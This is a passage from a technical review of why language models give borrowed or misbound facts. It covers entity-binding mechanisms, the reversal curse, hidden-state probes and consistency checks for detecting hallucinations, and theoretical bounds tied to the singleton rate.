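Suppose the memory stores two points on a line, 0 and 1, and each attracts anything within 0.8 of it. A search that starts at 0.1 is close enough to be attracted only by 0, so it ends there. A search that starts at 0.3 is attracted by both points and ends at 0.5, which is a new memory. Classical spurious states typically become a problem when a network stores too many patterns, but this new memory needs only two. Hoover and colleagues suggest that a hallucination may similarly be a plausible combination of stored facts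 that matches none of them. They tested their memory on artificial points and on compressed images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, not on language models. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also uses spurious states to connect associative memory with diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

The analogy fits some hallucinations better than others. A borrowed fact is usually intact, such as a real birthplace attached to the wrong person, whereas a spurious memory is a blend that may not be true of anything. A merged biography, such as Dick Hanley's, is a closer match, but even there the model combined an exact year from each man rather than averaging their dates.

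## How a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity

Merged biographies are failures of binding, the task of keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity.

If an attribute comes from the prompt, the model has to track it in its hidden states. If it comes from the training text, the weights have to link it to the right entity. An example from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) requires both. In the prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. The prompt links Bob to Thailand, and the weights link Thailand to Bangkok. If the model answered "Paris", it would probably have confused Bob with Alice, which is an error in binding facts from the prompt. If it answered "Phuket", it would have matched Bob with the right country but recalled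 the wrong city.

### Binding IDs

According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model marks each pair in the prompt with a binding ID, a vector that it adds to the hidden states of both members:

*hidden state = content + binding ID*

The model assigns one ID to Alice and France and another to Bob and Thailand. When a question is about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's ID.

To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many prompts with different names and countries. They then added this difference to the hidden state for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand, which swapped the countries' IDs without changing the rest of the prompt. The model, LLaMA 30B, then matched Alice with Bangkok and Bob with Paris. Measured against the original pairs, its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Guessing between the two answers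 would have given about 50%, so the model had reliably reversed the pairs. Swapping the names' IDs had the same effect, and swapping both the names' and the countries' IDs brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

Binding IDs also work across tasks. In prompts about three people and their countries, IDs taken from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy, compared with about 30% when Feng and Steinhardt removed the IDs. When they moved one ID close to another, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs. Larger models used binding IDs more reliably, although Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that relied on a different mechanism.

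### Position, content and pointers

Those experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found three mechanisms working together. Their method was to copy the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another, just before the model retrieves the answer:

- The receiving prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
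- The other prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

The model's answer after the copy depends on what the copied hidden state contains. If it contains a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the receiving prompt, because Ann came second in the original prompt. If it contains the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They confirmed that the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer rather than the answer itself by copying a hidden state at the same layer when the answer didn't occur in the receiving prompt. The model then failed to give that answer.

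Position almost fully determined the answer for items at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from items close to the right position, so a model that relied on position alone would often give someone the drink of the person mentioned just before or after. The name and the pointer are more precise and make up for much of this imprecision. A formula that combined all three mechanisms closely matched the model's probabilities, scoring 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

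Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that the position is based on the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models tested, when the question was about someone like Carol, the hidden state resembled the usual state for a second fact more than the usual state for a third at least 96% of the time. Zhou could also redirect a question to another fact in a new list of four by adding a vector calculated from other lists. This worked 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B but only 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors for later facts lie closer together, which may be why position becomes unreliable in longer lists.

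### When binding in the prompt fails

Binding errors also occur in practical tasks. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents chose the right tool every time but sometimes used it on the wrong entity, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a similar error in models that process images, in which the model gives one object an attribute copied from another visible object of the same kind.

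Models vary widely in how many entity-attribute pairs they can keep track of. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of entities and their assigned tasks, added filler and asked for one entity's task. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which accuracy falls halfway from its level for a single pair to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, capacity ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for models with newer ones. Size alone didn't guarantee higher capacity, since Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights both reached only 4. In a finer test of models with up to 3 billion weights, however, doubling the size raised capacity by about 75%. The largest current models can probably handle many more pairs.

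A model that answers wrongly may still have the correct pairing in its hidden state. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs and trained probes to read the right answer from the hidden state. When the models answered wrongly, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. Pushing the hidden state toward the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

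A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), compared probes of the hidden state with decoders given only the model's scores for the candidate answers. On errors from late in training, it found no good evidence that the hidden state held more information than those scores. When a probe recovers the right answer in these cases, it may be because that answer scored close behind the one the model gave, rather than because the model had the right answer and failed to use it.

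Hidden states can also mix attributes from different entities. In one test from *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the prompt gave colors to two entities. At the target entity's token, a probe could read the other entity's colors almost as well as the target's own, and equally well after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that models look up the pairing again in the earlier text when needed, rather than storing it in a separate slot for each entity. A model can't do this with a fact from its training text, because that text is no longer available.

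### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that it comes from a failure to bind facts in the weights:

1. A transformer can learn to reverse facts if every entity has its own vector.
2. It can't if the entities have names made of several tokens, as in ordinary text.
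3. The problem must therefore lie in how the model gets from names to entities and back.
4. One cause is inconsistency. The model represents Mary Stone differently when it reads her name as a subject and when it predicts her name as an answer, so it doesn't connect what it learns in the two roles.
5. The other cause is entanglement. Names that share tokens activate some of the same parts of the network, so learning about one person also changes the representation of another.

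For the first premise, Wang and Sun trained transformers on both directions of some invented facts and one direction of others, then tested the missing directions. They scored each test as 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. The average score was between 0.81 and 0.98. When they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0%.

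The fifth premise follows from how training works. Suppose that two names produce activations *α* and *β* in the MLP that helps convert them into representations *a* and *b*. If *gₐ* and *g_b* are the changes that training calls for in each, one step of size *η* changes *a* by

*Δa = η [(α · α) gₐ + (α · β) g_b]*

The last term is the leak from the other person. If *α* is (1, 1, 0) and *β* is (0, 1, 1), then *α · β* is 1 and *β · β* is 2, so a correction to *b* also moves *a* in the same direction, by half as much. Overlapping keys cause the same kind of interference in an associative memory.

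To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the answer's internal representation instead of its name. These models could reverse many facts, but did worse with more layers or more shared names. When 20 entities shared each first or last name, deeper models' performance could drop to nearly zero. A memory layer that gave each name almost its own vector helped a lot, while a wider model with about as many weights in the corresponding part improved only slightly. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer didn't help, which suggests that inconsistency must be fixed first.

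The experiments are good evidence that shared names interfere with learning. The evidence for inconsistency is less direct, because the new training method changed more than whether the two representations matched. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers some further support for inconsistency. It proves that adding training examples that map each entity to itself makes reversal possible in a simplified transformer. These examples connect the entity as input with the entity as output, so they may repair the inconsistency without a new architecture.

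The problem is often milder in large models trained on web text, as Calderon and colleagues found when they tested GPT-5 with reversed questions. Web text probably states many facts in both directions.

The reversal curse also differs from a borrowed fact because it explains why a model can't find the right answer, but not why it would give a particular wrong one. Entanglement is more relevant, since Wang and Sun use the example of two people with similar names whose facts should stay separate. Entanglement could produce errors by the neighbor route, but Wang and Sun used only invented entities and didn't report whose facts the model gave when it was wrong.

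### Familiarity without identity

Some newer models, called hybrid models, have two kinds of memory for the prompt. Attention can look up individual tokens, while the recurrent state is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. To study these memories separately, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let models read a text, deleted one memory and then asked a question.

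With only the attention memory, the four main models found the right entry in a small dictionary 64% to 99% of the time. With only the recurrent state, they never did. But the recurrent state did retain something about the words. After reading a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", models with only this state often claimed that "sleep" had been on it. The test comes from psychology, where people make the same mistake. The table shows how often the models said that a word had been on the list, in percent:

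| Recurrent state only | Word on the list | Absent word that fits the theme | Absent, unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98 | 87 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93 | 89 | 1 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 72 | 45 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 99 | 18 |

Using the information preserved in its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-9B could distinguish words related to the list from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but could barely tell which related words it had read.

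In a second test, models were given lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether "sunlight" was on the list. The effect was much weaker than in the first test. Qwen3.5-4B accepted such words 32% of the time when both parts were on the list, and 18% or 5% when only one was. If each part had independently caused false acceptances at those rates, the two together would have produced about 22%, so the combination added only about 10 points. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of the combined words but also 68% of unrelated ones, so its result is weak evidence of the effect.

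The experiment shows that a network can hold a strong signal that something is familiar without the information needed to identify it. It doesn't show that hybrid models normally accept absent theme words, since none of the four did with both memories intact, and deleting half of a model's memory may itself disrupt how it answers. Something similar may have happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy's name but attributed someone else's paper to him, but that error involved knowledge in the weights, which Afendulev and colleagues didn't test.

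### Whether borrowed facts are binding failures

**The wrong-relation route** fits the idea of binding best. When a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, it has lost track of the city's role in his life. Chicago does belong with Obama, so this requires a slightly broader definition of binding, in which the model must keep track of the relation as well as the entity. Zhou found that models represent such roles for facts in the prompt. After "Alice loves Bob", the hidden state depended on whether the question was about the person who loves or the person who is loved.

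Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, suggest how training could weaken this ability. They trained small models to continue patterns such as "A B A" and "A B B", with arbitrary tokens in place of the letters. In one version, each token appeared only as A or only as B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens learned this version well but failed when the test reversed the roles, apparently because they had learned each token's role instead of the pattern. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test. These patterns are far simpler than facts about people, but if the same thing happens with facts in the weights, a name that nearly always fills one role could turn up in that role even when the question asks about a different one.

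**The neighbor route** also looks like a binding failure, because the model gives one entity's attribute to another. In a prompt, a model can find a fact in a list by its position. Facts in the weights have no position, however, so the mechanism must be at least partly different. Recalling a stored fact is more like looking it up by name, so errors could come from similar names or similar hidden states.

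Binding is a poor explanation for the default route. When a model gives Adam Doe the default birthplace, there is nothing to bind, and better binding wouldn't supply the right birthplace.

No study appears to link errors in stored knowledge to the mechanisms that bind attributes to entities in a prompt. Most experiments on prompts avoid the issue by design. Ravulapalli and colleagues, for instance, paired entities and tasks at random in every trial so that the models couldn't use anything they had learned in training.

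In the Scientist QA results, models that confused similar scientists from memory rarely did so with both profiles in the prompt, which suggests that a model can have one problem without the other. A harder test would add more such profiles to the prompt until the models made mistakes. If the same similarity causes both kinds of error, the pairs that a model confuses from memory should also be the ones it confuses most often in the prompt, even when their profiles are far apart.

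## Whether a borrowed fact can be detected from the model's internal states

If a model's hidden states differ when it gives a borrowed fact, a probe could flag the answer without looking anything up. Probes detect many errors this way, but they do much worse when the wrong answer depends strongly on the name in the question, as it probably does when a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

### The case for detection

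In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states for true and false statements, and it could tell the two apart. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reported that the signal is strongest at a few informative tokens, and used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers from a model. However, Li, Ma and Wang point out in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) that the 2024 paper's probes generalized to new datasets only slightly better than the model's output scores.

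A probe could detect that an answer is wrong without containing any information about the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore set a harder test. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model, adding the true answer if it never came up. They then measured how well different scores ranked these answers:

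*K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer*

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of the answer. The other came from a linear probe on the hidden state. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, but the gap varied from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

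One of their examples looks like a borrowed fact that arrived by the neighbor route. The question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The probe ranked the answers correctly:

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |
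| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |

Ranking several answers to one question is easier than detecting an error, though. A detector typically scores a single answer and must use the same cutoff for every question. With a cutoff of 0.1, this probe would flag "BMW" but also the correct answer, "Volvo". Even picking the answer the probe scored highest among all 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

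Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that works while a model is writing:

1. They had models write long, detailed answers about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and the literature on a subject.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labeled the names, dates and citations in each answer as supported or not.
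3. They trained a probe to score every token. An entity's score is that of its highest-scoring token.

A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, and 0.90 when the researchers also trained a small set of weights added to the model. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the best probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones. The labels are noisy. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling method found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as wrong.

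Obeso and colleagues designed the probe to find invented entities, and they acknowledge that it has nothing obvious to flag when a false claim relates two real ones. This is a serious limitation here because a borrowed fact usually links a real person to a real place, employer or prize. Their results on short trivia questions are more encouraging, since the best probe reached 0.98 and wrong answers to such questions usually name something real. But the researchers didn't separate those errors by cause, so the score could come mostly from detecting guesses about things the model barely knew.

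The probes also worked almost as well on text from other models, with scores typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe has no access to the process that produced another model's text, so it must rely partly on information stored in its own model, or on general signs that a claim is doubtful.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the answer is true. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They classed a wrong answer as associated if, in their attention-blocking test, it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did. They measured this dependence as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without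 the block, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors and correct answers depended on the same parts of the network. At successive depths, the researchers damaged the hidden states at the name, blocked attention from the last token to the name, and damaged the hidden states at the last token. The interventions that changed correct answers also changed associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

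The hidden states showed the same division. In Llama's middle layers, the hidden-state vectors for the name were about 5% shorter in unassociated errors than in correct answers, while those in associated errors were about as long as in correct answers. By layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many questions share.

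Part of this follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They accept that the attention test repeats the labeling procedure. They treat the tests on hidden states as independent, but these aren't fully independent, because damaging the name's hidden states affects the answer mainly through the same attention. Still, the definition didn't guarantee that associated errors would overlap with correct answers, because the two could have differed in some other way that a probe could detect.

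To look for such a difference, the researchers trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. They tested them on 200 of each and repeated this with five random splits. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
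| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's best probe reached 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. The model's probabilities did not help detect associated errors. A probe score of 0.69 is clearly better than chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates these errors from correct answers. That information may not be about truth, since a probe could also learn that the model gets, say, spouses wrong more often than birth dates.

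The overlap also limits refusal tuning, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. The tuned model declined 82% of new questions of the same kind when the errors were unassociated, but only 33% when they were associated.

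The model trained on unassociated errors was no more likely to decline questions that had led to associated errors (28%) than questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors didn't carry over to unassociated ones either, with a refusal rate of 23.5%.

### What the labels leave out

For roughly the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. At face value, nearly all errors about obscure people are the kind that probes detect well, and few are borrowed from a neighbor.

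An error that counts as "unassociated" can still depend on the name about as much as a typical correct answer does. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it too.

The invented fencers from the additive account show how this could hide a borrowed fact. With the name blocked, the relation alone gives football a probability of 59%, basketball 36% and fencing 5%. The famous fencer's name changes these to 7%, 4% and 88%, a divergence of 0.60 bits. The obscure fencer who shares a basketball player's surname changes them to 35%, 57% and 8%, a divergence of only 0.04 bits. If the famous fencer is typical of correct answers, the test would classify this error as unassociated, even though the surname changed the answer from football to basketball.

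The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model makes up a Korean father for someone with a Korean name, blocking the name could change the answer enough for the error to count as associated. Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether any wrong answer was true of a neighbor, or of the same person in a different relation. Their two groups therefore reflect how strongly an answer depends on the name, not whether it was borrowed or invented, and the probes probably detect that dependence.

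The default route should mostly produce unassociated errors, while the wrong-relation route should mostly produce associated ones. Neighbor errors could fall into either group, depending on how strongly the model associates the target's name with the neighbor. For obscure targets, this association may well be weak more often than strong.

### What a detector would catch

An AUROC doesn't say how many errors a user would still see. Suppose Llama gives 1,000 answers about people in the most popular group, with 520 correct, 140 associated errors and 340 unassociated errors. A detector flags the highest-scoring answers, with a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. If its scores are normally distributed with the same variance in every group, the share of errors it catches is

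*share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.28)*

Here *Φ* gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, *Φ⁻¹* is its inverse, and 1.28 is the cutoff that 10% of correct answers exceed. An AUROC of 0.69 gives 28%, and an AUROC of 0.93 gives 79%.

| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 520 | 52 | 468 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 39 | 101 |
| Unassociated errors | 340 | 268 | 72 |

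The detector lowers the error rate from 48% of all answers to 27% of those it lets through. Associated errors make up 58% of the remaining errors, up from 29% before filtering.

The calculation also assumes that a single detector can reach both AUROCs, whereas Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error. When they trained on a mixture, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Finally, the calculation assumes that the AUROCs, which come from people of all levels of popularity, also hold for popular people alone. They may be lower for that group, because a probe can't use the difference between famous and obscure names.

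The measured hit rates suggest that the formula, which assumes normal distributions, understates how much easier unassociated errors are to detect than associated ones. Llama's probe for unassociated errors caught 88% of them while wrongly flagging 11% of correct answers, which is better than the formula predicts. The probe for associated errors caught 43% while wrongly flagging 23% of correct answers, and the formula predicts 48% at that false-alarm rate.

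Among 1,000 answers about the least popular group of people, only 50 would be correct. The same detector would catch 745 of the 950 errors, but it would let through the other 205 along with 45 correct answers, so 82% of the answers it let through would be wrong. A much stricter cutoff would remove more errors, but also many of the few correct answers. Obeso and colleagues found this trade-off when they made a model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score got too high. To reduce errors substantially, they had to give up about half of the correct answers.

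### Guesses based on a surname

The closest test of borrowed facts is in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on half of them. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and used a number *ρ* to set the strength of the link. Surnames carried no information at *ρ* = 0 and determined the attribute 90% of the time at *ρ* = 0.9.

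The researchers then asked about people who weren't in the training text, so the models could only guess. Some detectors worked well when surnames gave no clue to the facts. As *ρ* rose, all the detectors got worse, including linear probes on the hidden states and several measures of the model's uncertainty. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights. Refusal tuning also became less effective, and larger models, up to 1 billion weights, were no more resistant.

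These guesses resemble the South Korean citizenship that a model gives to Kye Ji-Su. When a model strongly associates a surname with a nationality, it answers confidently even about an unfamiliar person, and that confidence looks much like its confidence in a recalled fact.

Wang and colleagues also prove that this must happen in a simplified setting. They place inputs on a sphere, where labels follow a strong rule in some regions and are random in the rest, and fit a type of regression that memorizes its training data but still generalizes well. With enough data, its predictions become confident throughout the regions with a rule, even for inputs it has never seen, so a fixed confidence cutoff can't separate memorized facts from guesses there. But the rule in this setting is right 99% of the time, so most of the confident predictions are correct. The proof is therefore more relevant to whether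 confidence can distinguish memorized facts from good guesses than to whether it can distinguish true answers from false ones.

To test larger models, the researchers put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They measured association by the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in the question and those that mention the entities in the model's answer:

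*overlap = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either*

With more overlap, the models rated themselves as more confident and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts. Every detector also did worse as overlap increased in GPT-OSS and Qwen, the two open models whose internal signals were accessible. In the fifth of questions with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance.

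This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' results and uses a more direct measure of association. But Ni and colleagues found that right answers also tend to appear alongside the target in texts, so confidence that rises with overlap is often reasonable. That does not explain as well why the detectors could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Why repeated answers can agree

A popular way to detect errors is to check whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, which doesn't require access to hidden states. This works if the model spreads its probability over many answers when it hasn't learned the right one. Cheang and colleagues generated five answers per question and scored their agreement. The score detected Llama's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but its associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.62.

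In the earlier example of an associative memory where an obscure entity borrows a famous one's answer, that answer has a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 0.5, a common setting that makes likely answers even likelier, 15 sampled answers would all agree about 96% of the time. For the obscure fencer whose default answer is football at 55%, all 15 would agree less than 1% of the time. Sampling therefore detects the fencer's weak default, but it misses the borrowed answer and would also miss a default that the model gives with high confidence, such as a very common nationality.

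Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples as well as in its most likely answer. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on trivia and science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
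| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from the selection of errors, since the researchers chose ones on which all samples agreed. No correct answer can be more consistent than that, and some are less consistent, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The drop for the probes is better evidence, because the selection didn't use hidden states. Despite the drop, the probes did far better than Cheang and colleagues' probes did on associated errors. So answering the same way every time is a different property from depending strongly on the name, although the two probably overlap.

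Such errors may also make up a larger share of the total as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, the number of errors that varied fell sharply with model size, while the number repeated every time stayed about the same or rose slightly. Models can also make high-certainty errors on facts they have learned. In *HACK* (2025), these were between 9% and 43% of the errors on learned facts, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

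A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Part of the reason must be that the larger model answers more questions correctly. But models may share borrowed facts more often than other errors, since they train on much of the same web text and could learn the same associations from it.

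Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on its phrasing, which resampling can't do. All the samples come from the same prompt, so a phrase that brings up the wrong entity does so every time. A rewording can remove that phrase, which may be why Kim and colleagues could recover the right answer to many questions this way. No consistency check is likely to catch the wrong answers that remained after their rewordings.

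### What hidden states add

Even a good probe is of limited use if the model's output is enough to detect the same errors. Li and colleagues measured how much a probe adds in two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using only questions about cybersecurity. They first built a detector that used the question, the text of the answer, its probabilities, and the agreement among repeated samples, but not the hidden states. They then added a probe that reads the hidden states.

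| Task and model | Output signals | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recalling identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

For Llama, hidden states added 0.004 on recall and 0.039 on multiple choice. The recall task left little room for improvement, since the identifier strings alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. It also barely tested for borrowed facts. The models had to give the catalog number of a described attack technique or software weakness, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a number missing from the catalog. A borrowed fact, such as the real number of a different weakness, therefore counted as correct. In the multiple-choice task, a wrong answer was a real option that didn't fit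 the question. Errors were harder to detect there and hidden states helped more, so hidden states may be most useful for errors that look plausible from the output alone.

Some detectors replace the trained probe with a simple geometric measure, such as how widely a response's hidden states spread out. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three of these measures on Llama 3.1 8B in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They wrote right and wrong numerical answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and fed them to the model as if they were its own. With the three subjects mixed, two of the measures detected irrelevant responses with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, and the third detected self-contradictory ones almost perfectly. None exceeded 0.60 for answers that were merely false. A borrowed fact is relevant and coherent, so a detector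 could score well on a general hallucination test by catching very different errors.

The measures failed on mixed subjects mainly because they varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with six altered versions, made by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5. The AUROC for small errors then rose from about 0.56 to 0.96 for the best measures. Like the ranking in *Inside-Out*, this method compares several answers to the same question, which seems to work better than applying one cutoff to all answers. For a borrowed fact, the alternatives would have to include the true answer, and the model may be more likely to give the neighbor's answer. The researchers chose the wrong numbers themselves, so their test doesn't cover wrong answers that the model is more likely to give than the right one.

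Plausible errors are also hard to detect when the correct information is in a source text. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) trained a small separate model to hide each word of an answer and look for a match in the source. It caught 76% of obvious and 83% of subtle additions that the source didn't support, but only 16% of obvious and 18% of subtle contradictions of the source. In one example, an answer says that a law applies to employers with "twenty or more" employees where the source says "four to fifteen". Contradictions like this closely match text in the source, which makes the false word look supported. A borrowed fact could escape a probe for a similar reason, because most of what surrounds it in the model's memory is true. This is only an analogy, since the method doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the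 answer. Output-based detectors that need extra runs of the model don't solve the problem, since *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that they scored near chance on RAGTruth, the dataset Yamada and Arase used.

Detection is also limited by what information the model contains, however good the probe. *D-Score* (2026) considers an ideal probe with access to everything inside a model, and separates the false claims that probe could detect from those for which the model may lack the necessary information. The Volvo example belongs in the first group, because the hidden states favored the right company. If a model has never stored an obscure composer's birthplace, an ideal probe could still detect that the model recalls very little about him. The probe would have much less evidence if his name strongly triggered recall of someone else's birthplace.

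## Whether training can prevent borrowed facts

A detector can flag a borrowed fact, but the association behind it stays in the model's weights. Training might remove the cause by teaching the model the right fact, or might teach the model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Recent proofs show that both approaches have limits, because a language model will make some errors about arbitrary facts, but they don't show that the wrong answers will come from neighboring entities.

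### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* starts from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as judging whether statements are true. Any language model can act as a judge if we accept every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Then

*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ*

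Here *δ* measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in text. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose that of ten sentences giving birthdays, four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different person's. The singleton rate is 3/10. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next birthday to come up belongs to someone the text hasn't covered. The model can only guess that date, and it will nearly always be wrong.

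Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, give the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

*error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training statements. For ten million birthday statements with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least about 15%. This minimum approaches 20% as *N* grows.

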